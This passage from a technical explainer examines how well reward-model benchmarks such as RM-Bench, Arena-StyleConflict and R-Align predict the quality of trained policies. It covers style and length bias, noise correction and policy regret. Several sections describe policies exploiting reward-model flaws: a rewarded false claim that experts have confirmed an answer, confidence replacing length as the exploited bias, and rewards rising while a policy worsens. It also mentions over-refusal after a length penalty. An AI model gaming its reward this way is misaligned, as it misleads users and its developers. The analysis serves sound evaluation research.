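The top row was the leading model of 2024, with an overall average of 70.1%. Its accuracy fell below chance when style favoured the wrong answer. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR differ by only two points on matched pairs but by 35 on hard ones, so the hard scores mostly separate them by taste in style. Across the 20 leading models that Liu and colleagues list, easy and hard accuracy have a Pearson correlation of −0.82, or −0.68 without SOLAR. A benchmark whose better answers were usually the more polished ones would have ranked these models almost in reverse order of their hard accuracy. (The list exaggerates this, because a model with a low easy score needed a high hard score to get onto it.)

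Style has much less influence on the best newer model, whose easy and hard accuracies are only four points apart. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs. Even the smallest newer model in the table, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a higher normal accuracy than the leader of 2024. But normal accuracy has reached 96.9%, which leaves little room to tell the next generation of reward models apart.

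### Does RM-Bench predict better policies?

Liu and colleagues tested RM-Bench on four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. The four policies trained with these reward models all started from Tulu 2 13B and used the same PPO data and settings.

In chat, policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy lost less of their Arena-Hard score under style control and did relatively better under AlpacaEval's length control. These results suggest that policies inherit their reward models' style preferences, which supports the arrow from Z to D, but they are not evidence that the benchmark measures correctness.

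The more relevant experiment used tests of mathematics, code and safety. The Pearson correlation with policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. Both p-values fit a sample of 12, which is four policies measured on three groups of tasks, but the three results from each policy are not independent. With four independent policies, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.55, positive or negative, 45% of the time. The difference between 0.55 and 0.21 is therefore very weak evidence that RM-Bench predicts better.

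This experiment also isn't a clean test of matching. Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because they said code responses tend to share one style. Their reason is plausible, but the choice gave them some freedom in how to compute the correlation. Using normal accuracy for all three groups would have tested matching more directly.

In the best-of-n test, reward models chose among Tulu 2 13B's answers to code and mathematics problems, and those with higher RM-Bench scores tended to produce larger improvements. The paper cautions that the PPO results may not carry over to other base models or training methods.

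### Why a lower correlation can be noise

Matched pairs are often a small part of a benchmark, so accuracy on them is less precise. Noise in either the accuracy scores or the downstream results lowers the correlation between the two, an effect called attenuation, even if length played no part in that correlation.

Suppose the reward models' true matched accuracies average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the analyst has 200 matched pairs.

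1. The sampling variance of each accuracy is 60 × 40/200 = 12 squared points.
2. The true variance between reward models is 4² = 16 squared points.
3. The reliability of the matched scores is 16/(16 + 12) = 0.57.
4. A true correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes therefore appears as 0.8 × √0.57 ≈ 0.60.

| Number of pairs | Reliability | How a true correlation of 0.8 appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
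| 200 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Benchmark scores based on fewer pairs are noisier, which tends to lower their correlation with downstream results. This noise would produce a drop from 0.77 on all 2,000 pairs of a benchmark to 0.60 on its 200 matched pairs, even if length had no effect.

The true spread may be smaller than 4 points. Among the 20 reward models on the RM-Bench list, the standard deviation is 8.7 points for hard accuracy but only 2.8 for normal accuracy. With a true spread of 2 points and 200 pairs, the reliability would be 0.25, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.40.

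To correct for the noise, the analyst divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which here gives 0.60/√0.57 ≈ 0.80. If the outcomes are noisy too, the analyst divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, as in the multitrait-multimethod example.

The calculation above somewhat overstates the noise, because every reward model scores the same pairs, and an unusually difficult set lowers all their accuracies together. A better estimate comes from splitting the matched prompts into two random halves and correlating the reward models' accuracies on one half with their accuracies on the other. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h). For example, a correlation of 0.40 gives a reliability of 0.57.

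The correction does not make up for having few reward models. With nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.90. Dividing both ends by √0.57 widens the interval, which then runs from −0.14 to beyond 1, so the corrected correlation of 0.80 is less certain than the original 0.60.

As a control, the analyst can draw 200 pairs at random from the whole benchmark, correlate reward models' scores on them with the downstream outcomes, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the correlation for the 200 matched pairs falls well within the range of these 1,000 correlations, the drop is not evidence that length mattered. This control can mislead when reward models differ less on matched pairs than on the rest, so the split-half estimate is also worth computing.

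### Comparing rewrites with rewrites

A language model can rewrite responses to produce thousands of matched pairs, but when prompted to change one feature, it often changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this when measuring how strongly a reward model responds to a feature such as length.

Whether a film review starts with a vowel shouldn't affect its reward. In one test, researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started and nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review that started with a vowel had a reward of −7.6, and its rewrite, which didn't, had −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the typos caused the difference.

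Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. This version, which had no typos either, also scored −5.6. For a response y that has the feature, the estimated effect is

R(rewrite of the rewrite, with the feature) − R(rewrite, without the feature)

In the example, this gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Across the dataset, estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero as the number of typos grew, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

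The method assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. The vowel example meets both assumptions fairly well, since GPT-4o fixes typos in either direction. The assumptions are harder to meet for length. A model that shortens an answer may drop facts, and when it lengthens the answer again, it may add padding or new errors instead of restoring those facts. The accidental changes then differ by direction and don't cancel.

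With that caveat, Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from other differences between long and short answers. A developer could also use their estimates to measure length preference in a partial correlation, instead of estimates from unmatched pairs. *RATE* did not connect its estimates to downstream results.

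For the same reason, RM-Bench's normal accuracy is preferable to its hard accuracy. In each normal cell, GPT-4o has rewritten both responses the same number of times, so any patterns the rewriting introduces affect both. In the hard cells, it has rewritten the better response more times than the worse one. If summarising made the concise versions clumsy or incomplete, a low hard accuracy would partly reflect that damage. Even in the normal cells, a summary can leave out the error that made a response wrong, so someone should check the labels again after rewriting.

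### Pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer

Naturally occurring responses avoid these problems. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 human votes in Chatbot Arena. They selected English, single-turn prompts without code where one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter response. They then sampled 1,000 of these pairs.

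| Reward model | RM-Bench hard accuracy (%) | Arena-StyleConflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3 | 50.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 |

(The RM-Bench figures here pool all pairs instead of giving the four domains equal weight, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.)

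The average on the human votes is 32.8%, so these reward models usually preferred the longer response that the voter had rejected. The models also rank differently on the two tests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.30. The model that did best when style conflicted with correctness came second to last when style conflicted with voters' preferences. Five reward models are too few to establish how closely the tests agree, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model with a good RM-Bench score will resist length bias in ordinary conversation.

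The 32.8% probably makes the reward models look worse than they are. Suppose the longer response is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and voters choose the worse response 20% of the time. The shorter response then wins in 30 × 0.8 = 24 pairs where it is better and 70 × 0.2 = 14 pairs where it is worse. In a test built from those 38 pairs, 37% of the labels would be wrong, so a perfect reward model would score 63%.

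A high score on conflict pairs can also reflect a preference for short answers rather than good judgement. A scorer that always chose the shorter response would get 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. A rising score on such pairs is therefore convincing evidence of better judgement only alongside results on matched pairs.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce its style bias, aiming to make it worse on RM-Bench's easy pairs and better on its hard ones. Over five runs, hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy, measured on pairs matched for style, slipped from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model had become much less dependent on style but no better at recognising the right answer when style was equal. Someone who looked only at the hard pairs could have mistaken the 14-point gain for an improvement in that ability.

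A large accuracy gain on conflict pairs can improve a policy only slightly or not at all. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited the last layer of RM-Mistral-7B to weaken its response to superficial features, which raised its Arena-StyleConflict accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. They then trained two policies, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers out of 10. With the edited reward model, one policy's rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53, while the other's was nearly unchanged, at 4.01 instead of 4.02. Both policies also wrote shorter answers.

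### Checking matched pairs for leftover cues

A developer who has tried to match response pairs can test whether style still reveals which response is preferred. *Personalized RewardBench* runs this test on pairs whose responses should differ only in how well they suit a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response in each pair to satisfy the user's requirements and the other to avoid them.

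One test used simple classifiers trained to tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones by style alone. A classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", was right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the subject area. Another, which used length, sentence length, punctuation and similar features, was right 62% to 65% of the time. The paper concludes that style does not reliably reveal the better response. That is fair, but 65% is still well above chance, and the best reward model on the benchmark reached only 76%. The classifiers did have an advantage over the reward models, because they were trained on the benchmark's own data.

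Such a test should compare responses in pairs, as reward models do. Under standard assumptions, a classifier that labels single responses correctly 65% of the time could pick the better of two responses about 71% of the time.

In another test, a language model paraphrased every response, keeping its meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracies of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models did not rely on particular phrases, but not that they ignored length or organisation, which a paraphrase can leave largely unchanged. The accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from the paper's main results by up to 6.5 points, which is more than any change from paraphrasing.

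The chosen and rejected responses still differ in general quality, which is a more serious problem. Human annotators rated the chosen responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. The chosen responses also scored higher on factuality and relevance. A reward model with no information about the user could use these differences to beat chance, although the paper describes the two sets as equivalent in general quality. Rescoring the six reward models on only the pairs with matching annotator ratings would show how much of their accuracy depends on these differences.

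## Why agreement on fixed responses may not survive optimisation

Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's answers falsely claims that experts have confirmed it, and a reward model adds five points for the claim. A benchmark of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 responses, and probably none of them makes this claim, so the error would not lower the reward model's accuracy. Matching pairs for length or partialling out style would not reveal it either. But with β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(5/0.5), or about 22,000. If the answers' rewards are otherwise equal, 69% of the ideal policy's answers will make the false claim.

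A benchmark measures errors on responses that someone collected in advance, whereas training pushes the model towards the responses with the highest rewards, including those whose rewards are too high. Best-of-n does this less strongly. With 16 samples per prompt, the false claim would appear among the candidates for only 0.16% of prompts.

### Policy regret in a controlled experiment

Nobody can write down the true reward that human preferences represent, so it is hard to measure how much of that reward is lost by using an imperfect reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) got round this by training ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn stood in for the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations.

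Policy regret is the true reward that a policy misses out on because a developer optimised it for a proxy. To estimate it, Wen and colleagues compared policies that had the same starting point and training settings:

(J_proxy − J_start) / (J_true − J_start)

Here J is a policy's average true reward, and the subscript gives the reward it was trained on. If J is 2 for the starting policy, 6 for the policy trained on the true reward and 5 for the policy trained on the proxy, the ratio is 3/4, so training on the proxy produced three quarters of the gain from training on the true reward. A negative ratio means training on the proxy made the policy worse.

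The proxies' accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was informative, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different regret. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which makes them a severe test. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67.

There is a case in which accuracy would be enough. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share s of any gain in proxy reward is real. The share and the accuracy determine each other:

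accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

An accuracy of 60% means that about 10% of the gain in proxy reward is real, 75% means half and 90% means about 90%. True reward would then always rise with proxy reward, but more slowly. Wen and colleagues found cases that broke this pattern. When they used one reward model as the true reward, true reward hardly fell as they optimised harder for the proxies. When they used another, true reward fell for nearly all the proxies, although some were about as accurate as those in the first case.

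When Wen and colleagues made a benchmark from the starting policy's own responses, the correlation with downstream results fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. For PPO it rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. The gain for PPO may be small because PPO moves the policy away from those responses. Pairs of top-ranked and middling responses were the most useful for predicting PPO results, while pairs of middling and poor responses were for best-of-n. This fits the idea that a reward model has to be accurate about the responses that optimisation will reach.

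The experiment probably understates the problem, because randomly flipped labels make a reward model noisier without giving it a consistent bias that a policy could exploit, such as one toward confident wording. However, all 90 combinations come from ten closely related reward models, so the exact correlations may not hold for others.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged. But doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so two reward models with identical accuracy can produce different policies.

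Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, however accurate those scores are. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same number of steps.

An invented example with three possible answers to a prompt shows how:

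| Answer | Probability under the policy | True quality | Reward from model M | Reward from model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Model M puts all three answers in the right order, while N swaps the best two. But M's rewards have a variance of only 0.01 under this policy, compared with 0.25 for N, because M gives almost the same reward to the two answers the policy usually produces. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, average quality at first rises about 80 times as fast with N as with M. With enough training, M would produce the better policy, since it leads to excellent answers and N only to fair ones.

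Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy already gave excellent answers half the time, M's rewards would vary a lot. This dependence may be one reason the same reward model suits some starting policies better than others, and a benchmark score that ignores the policy can't reflect it.

The training method matters too. Some methods that compare each answer with its group's average also divide by the group's standard deviation. Most groups here would contain only poor and fair answers, and the division would make M's gap of 0.01 count as much as N's gap of 1. But it would also magnify meaningless differences between answers of equal quality.

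### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a reward model writes out its reasons, researchers can check whether it made a correct choice for a relevant reason. *R-Align* gives the example of a person upset about a failed presentation. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points. The choice counts as a success on a benchmark, yet a policy trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points.

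The paper compared two of these reward models on three benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, which contains written comments from human annotators. It used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a set of reference reasons.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RRM-32B (%) | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B (%) |
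|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Each reward model then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on eight downstream tests kept rising with Qwen3-14B and fell with RRM-32B. Ever-longer answers probably didn't cause the decline, because any answer more than 40% to 60% longer than a reference answer automatically lost.

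The paper's correlations with the downstream average, such as 0.366 for accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 for accuracy with sound reasons, fit a sample of seven policies, if the one trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. The other six averaged between 57.6 and 61.7. Recomputing the correlations without the RRM-32B policy changes the comparison considerably:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven policies | Accuracy, six policies | Accuracy with sound reasons, seven policies | Accuracy with sound reasons, six policies |
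|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy looks like a poor predictor mainly because of one policy. That policy shouldn't be dismissed as an outlier, because developers would most want to know about a reward model that goes wrong in training, and accuracy didn't predict this failure. But for the other six policies, checking the reasons improved the prediction only moderately.

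A training experiment gives better evidence that reasons matter. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model to give correct verdicts and another to give sound reasons as well. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on any of the benchmarks, but the policy trained with the second model scored 2.1 points higher. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the gain was 2.3 points.

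### Does the grader create the agreement?

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the reward models' reasons, which could produce a method effect. When *R-Align* tested Gemini 3 Pro as a reward model, only 1.6% of its correct verdicts on the human votes counted as unsound, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 in thinking mode, even though GPT-5 was more accurate. Gemini probably benefited from being compared with its own reasoning. None of the seven reward models behind the correlations is a Gemini model, but two were trained using reference reasons that Gemini wrote, so they may have picked up its way of explaining things.

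The source of the reference reasons seems to make little difference to the correlations, which are about equally high for all three benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, Gemini summarised human annotators' comments. For the other two, it had only the correct label and generated the reasons itself.

Gemini and the language models that judge some of the downstream tests may share preferences, which is harder to rule out. Language models judge three of the eight tests, and the other five have checkable answers. For the six policies with published results on each test, accuracy with sound reasons on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.84 with the average score on the judged tests, but only 0.32 with the average on the checkable ones. The other two benchmarks show a similar gap. The overall average also depends mostly on the judged tests. All six policies scored much higher than the untrained policy on those tests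 and slightly lower on the checkable ones.

Six policies are too few to establish that the two correlations differ. The training experiment also counts against a pure method effect, because requiring sound reasons raised the checked average by 1.7 points for the smaller reward model and 1.2 for the larger one. Most likely, sound reasons do help, but the 0.947 correlation exaggerates how well they predict results that don't depend on a language model's opinion.

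*R-Align* includes a human check of Gemini's grading on 53 verdicts, with good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). However, the annotators compared each explanation with Gemini's reference, so they didn't test the reference. A stronger check would have people or an unrelated model write a second set of references and see whether the ranking of reward models stays the same.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

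Correcting a known bias can change a policy in ways that a benchmark doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
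| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers given up when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at λ = 8, the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly.

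Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a developer removes one bias from the reward and the policy then exploits another. In their explanation, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

The harm is clearer than its cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The interval for free-form accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide (0.29 to 0.52), and the experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Still, a developer who had checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

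In another experiment, they re-examined a published correction that subtracts the reward expected for a response's length. Across all responses to all prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n chooses between, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-controlled win rate fell for two of the five reward models and rose for two others.

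### Why scores on fixed responses can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on fixed responses can always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response.

A small model shows why. Responses vary in length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. The reward model adds up all three, and a developer then removes length from the sum. With β = 1, rewarding one feature raises the average of each other feature by the correlation between the two in the starting policy's responses. Removing the reward for length therefore reverses the changes it caused in confidence and quality. The table gives the result for four starting policies.

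| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so every benchmark score is the same too. (In the published proof, length and confidence have a positive correlation in the middle two rows, so confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as relocation, which is a broad use of the word.)

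The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The benchmark's responses are not a sample from the starting policy.
- Training reaches the ideal policy for the given reward and β.
- Rewards stay within finite limits, and the features can vary separately.
- Someone has decided which features are irrelevant to quality.

If the benchmark's responses did come from the starting policy, an analyst who knew β could weight each one by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate fails when training favours responses that the starting policy almost never gives. In the example of the false expert claim, a sample of 4,000 responses would probably include none that make the claim.

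The theorem needs only one set of four starting policies with different outcomes, and it doesn't show how often real policies differ this much. It rules out a guarantee that benchmark scores will predict downstream results, but the scores can still be informative, as the correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 in Wen and colleagues' experiment show. A larger benchmark, or one with extra categories for sycophancy and style, would have the same limitation because its scores still wouldn't depend on the starting policy.

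Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify that a correction had worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough of the other features that might have changed. The other 13 left the outcome undetermined, mostly because they didn't measure how the correction affected a policy's quality. A method that improved answers with no side effects would also fall short of the standard if its developers hadn't checked for them, so these results don't show that the 30 corrections failed.

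### Measuring what the trained policy writes

A study that claims a benchmark predicts good policies should therefore examine more than one overall outcome. For each reward model, the researchers should train at least two starting policies from different lineages and measure four things in the answers:

| Property | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of free-form questions answered correctly, checked against a key |
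| Length | Average number of tokens on new prompts |
| Confidence | Average stated probability of being right, compared with the share that is right |
| Sycophancy | Share of correct answers that the policy gives up when the user objects |

They can then correlate the benchmark score with each column, separately for each starting policy. A benchmark that measures correctness should predict the correctness column for both policies. If it predicts length or unjustified confidence just as well, it has the same weakness as the benchmark that tracked polish in the two-by-two example, except that the weakness now appears in the behaviour of trained policies.

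Free-form questions matter because multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage from the length penalty. Higher confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. A change in length is a reason to look at the answers, but it isn't necessarily a fault.

A validation study needs at least two starting policies. In RewardBench 2's PPO experiments, reward models from a different lineage than the policy barely improved it, which a study with one starting policy could miss. If the results for two policies disagree, the benchmark's claim needs narrowing, and even if they agree, a third policy could still behave differently.

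Measuring four properties won't catch every harmful change either. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained with a similar length penalty became too quick to refuse requests, and the four measures might not detect this. Researchers can only report that they found no harmful change in the properties they measured.

### Cost and savings

Measuring trained policies uses some of the compute that a benchmark is meant to save. Malik and colleagues needed 768 GPU-hours for each PPO run. At that rate, testing 17 reward models on two starting policies would take about 26,000 GPU-hours, while scoring the same 17 on the benchmark takes a little over two hours.

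The benchmark's makers would have to run the study only once. A developer who compares ten candidate reward models by training a policy with each spends 7,680 GPU-hours, so the study would save at least as much compute as it used once four developers could safely skip that step. They could skip it safely only if their policies resembled the ones in the study.

Most developers would do better to use the benchmark to make a shortlist. A developer with ten candidates could train policies with the best three and measure the four properties in 2,304 GPU-hours, 70% less than testing all ten would take. They don't need a second starting policy, because they only need to know how the reward models work with their own. The benchmark may leave the best candidate off the shortlist. When benchmark scores are close, it makes sense to choose finalists that differ in base model or training data.

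Smaller experiments can reduce the compute needed even further. Lamparth and colleagues found the length penalty's side effects using a 3-billion-parameter policy, 600 training steps and a single GPU, although a larger policy might respond differently.

Best-of-n takes even less compute, because all the reward models can score the same sampled answers without any training. It is the right test for a developer who will use the reward model only for best-of-n. It is a limited substitute for PPO, because it can't select an answer that the starting policy didn't produce. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 3.2 for 64. A developer who plans to train the policy further from its starting point than that should run at least one short PPO test with the chosen reward model and check the answers at several points during training,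 since rewards rose steadily in the RRM-32B run even as the policy got worse.
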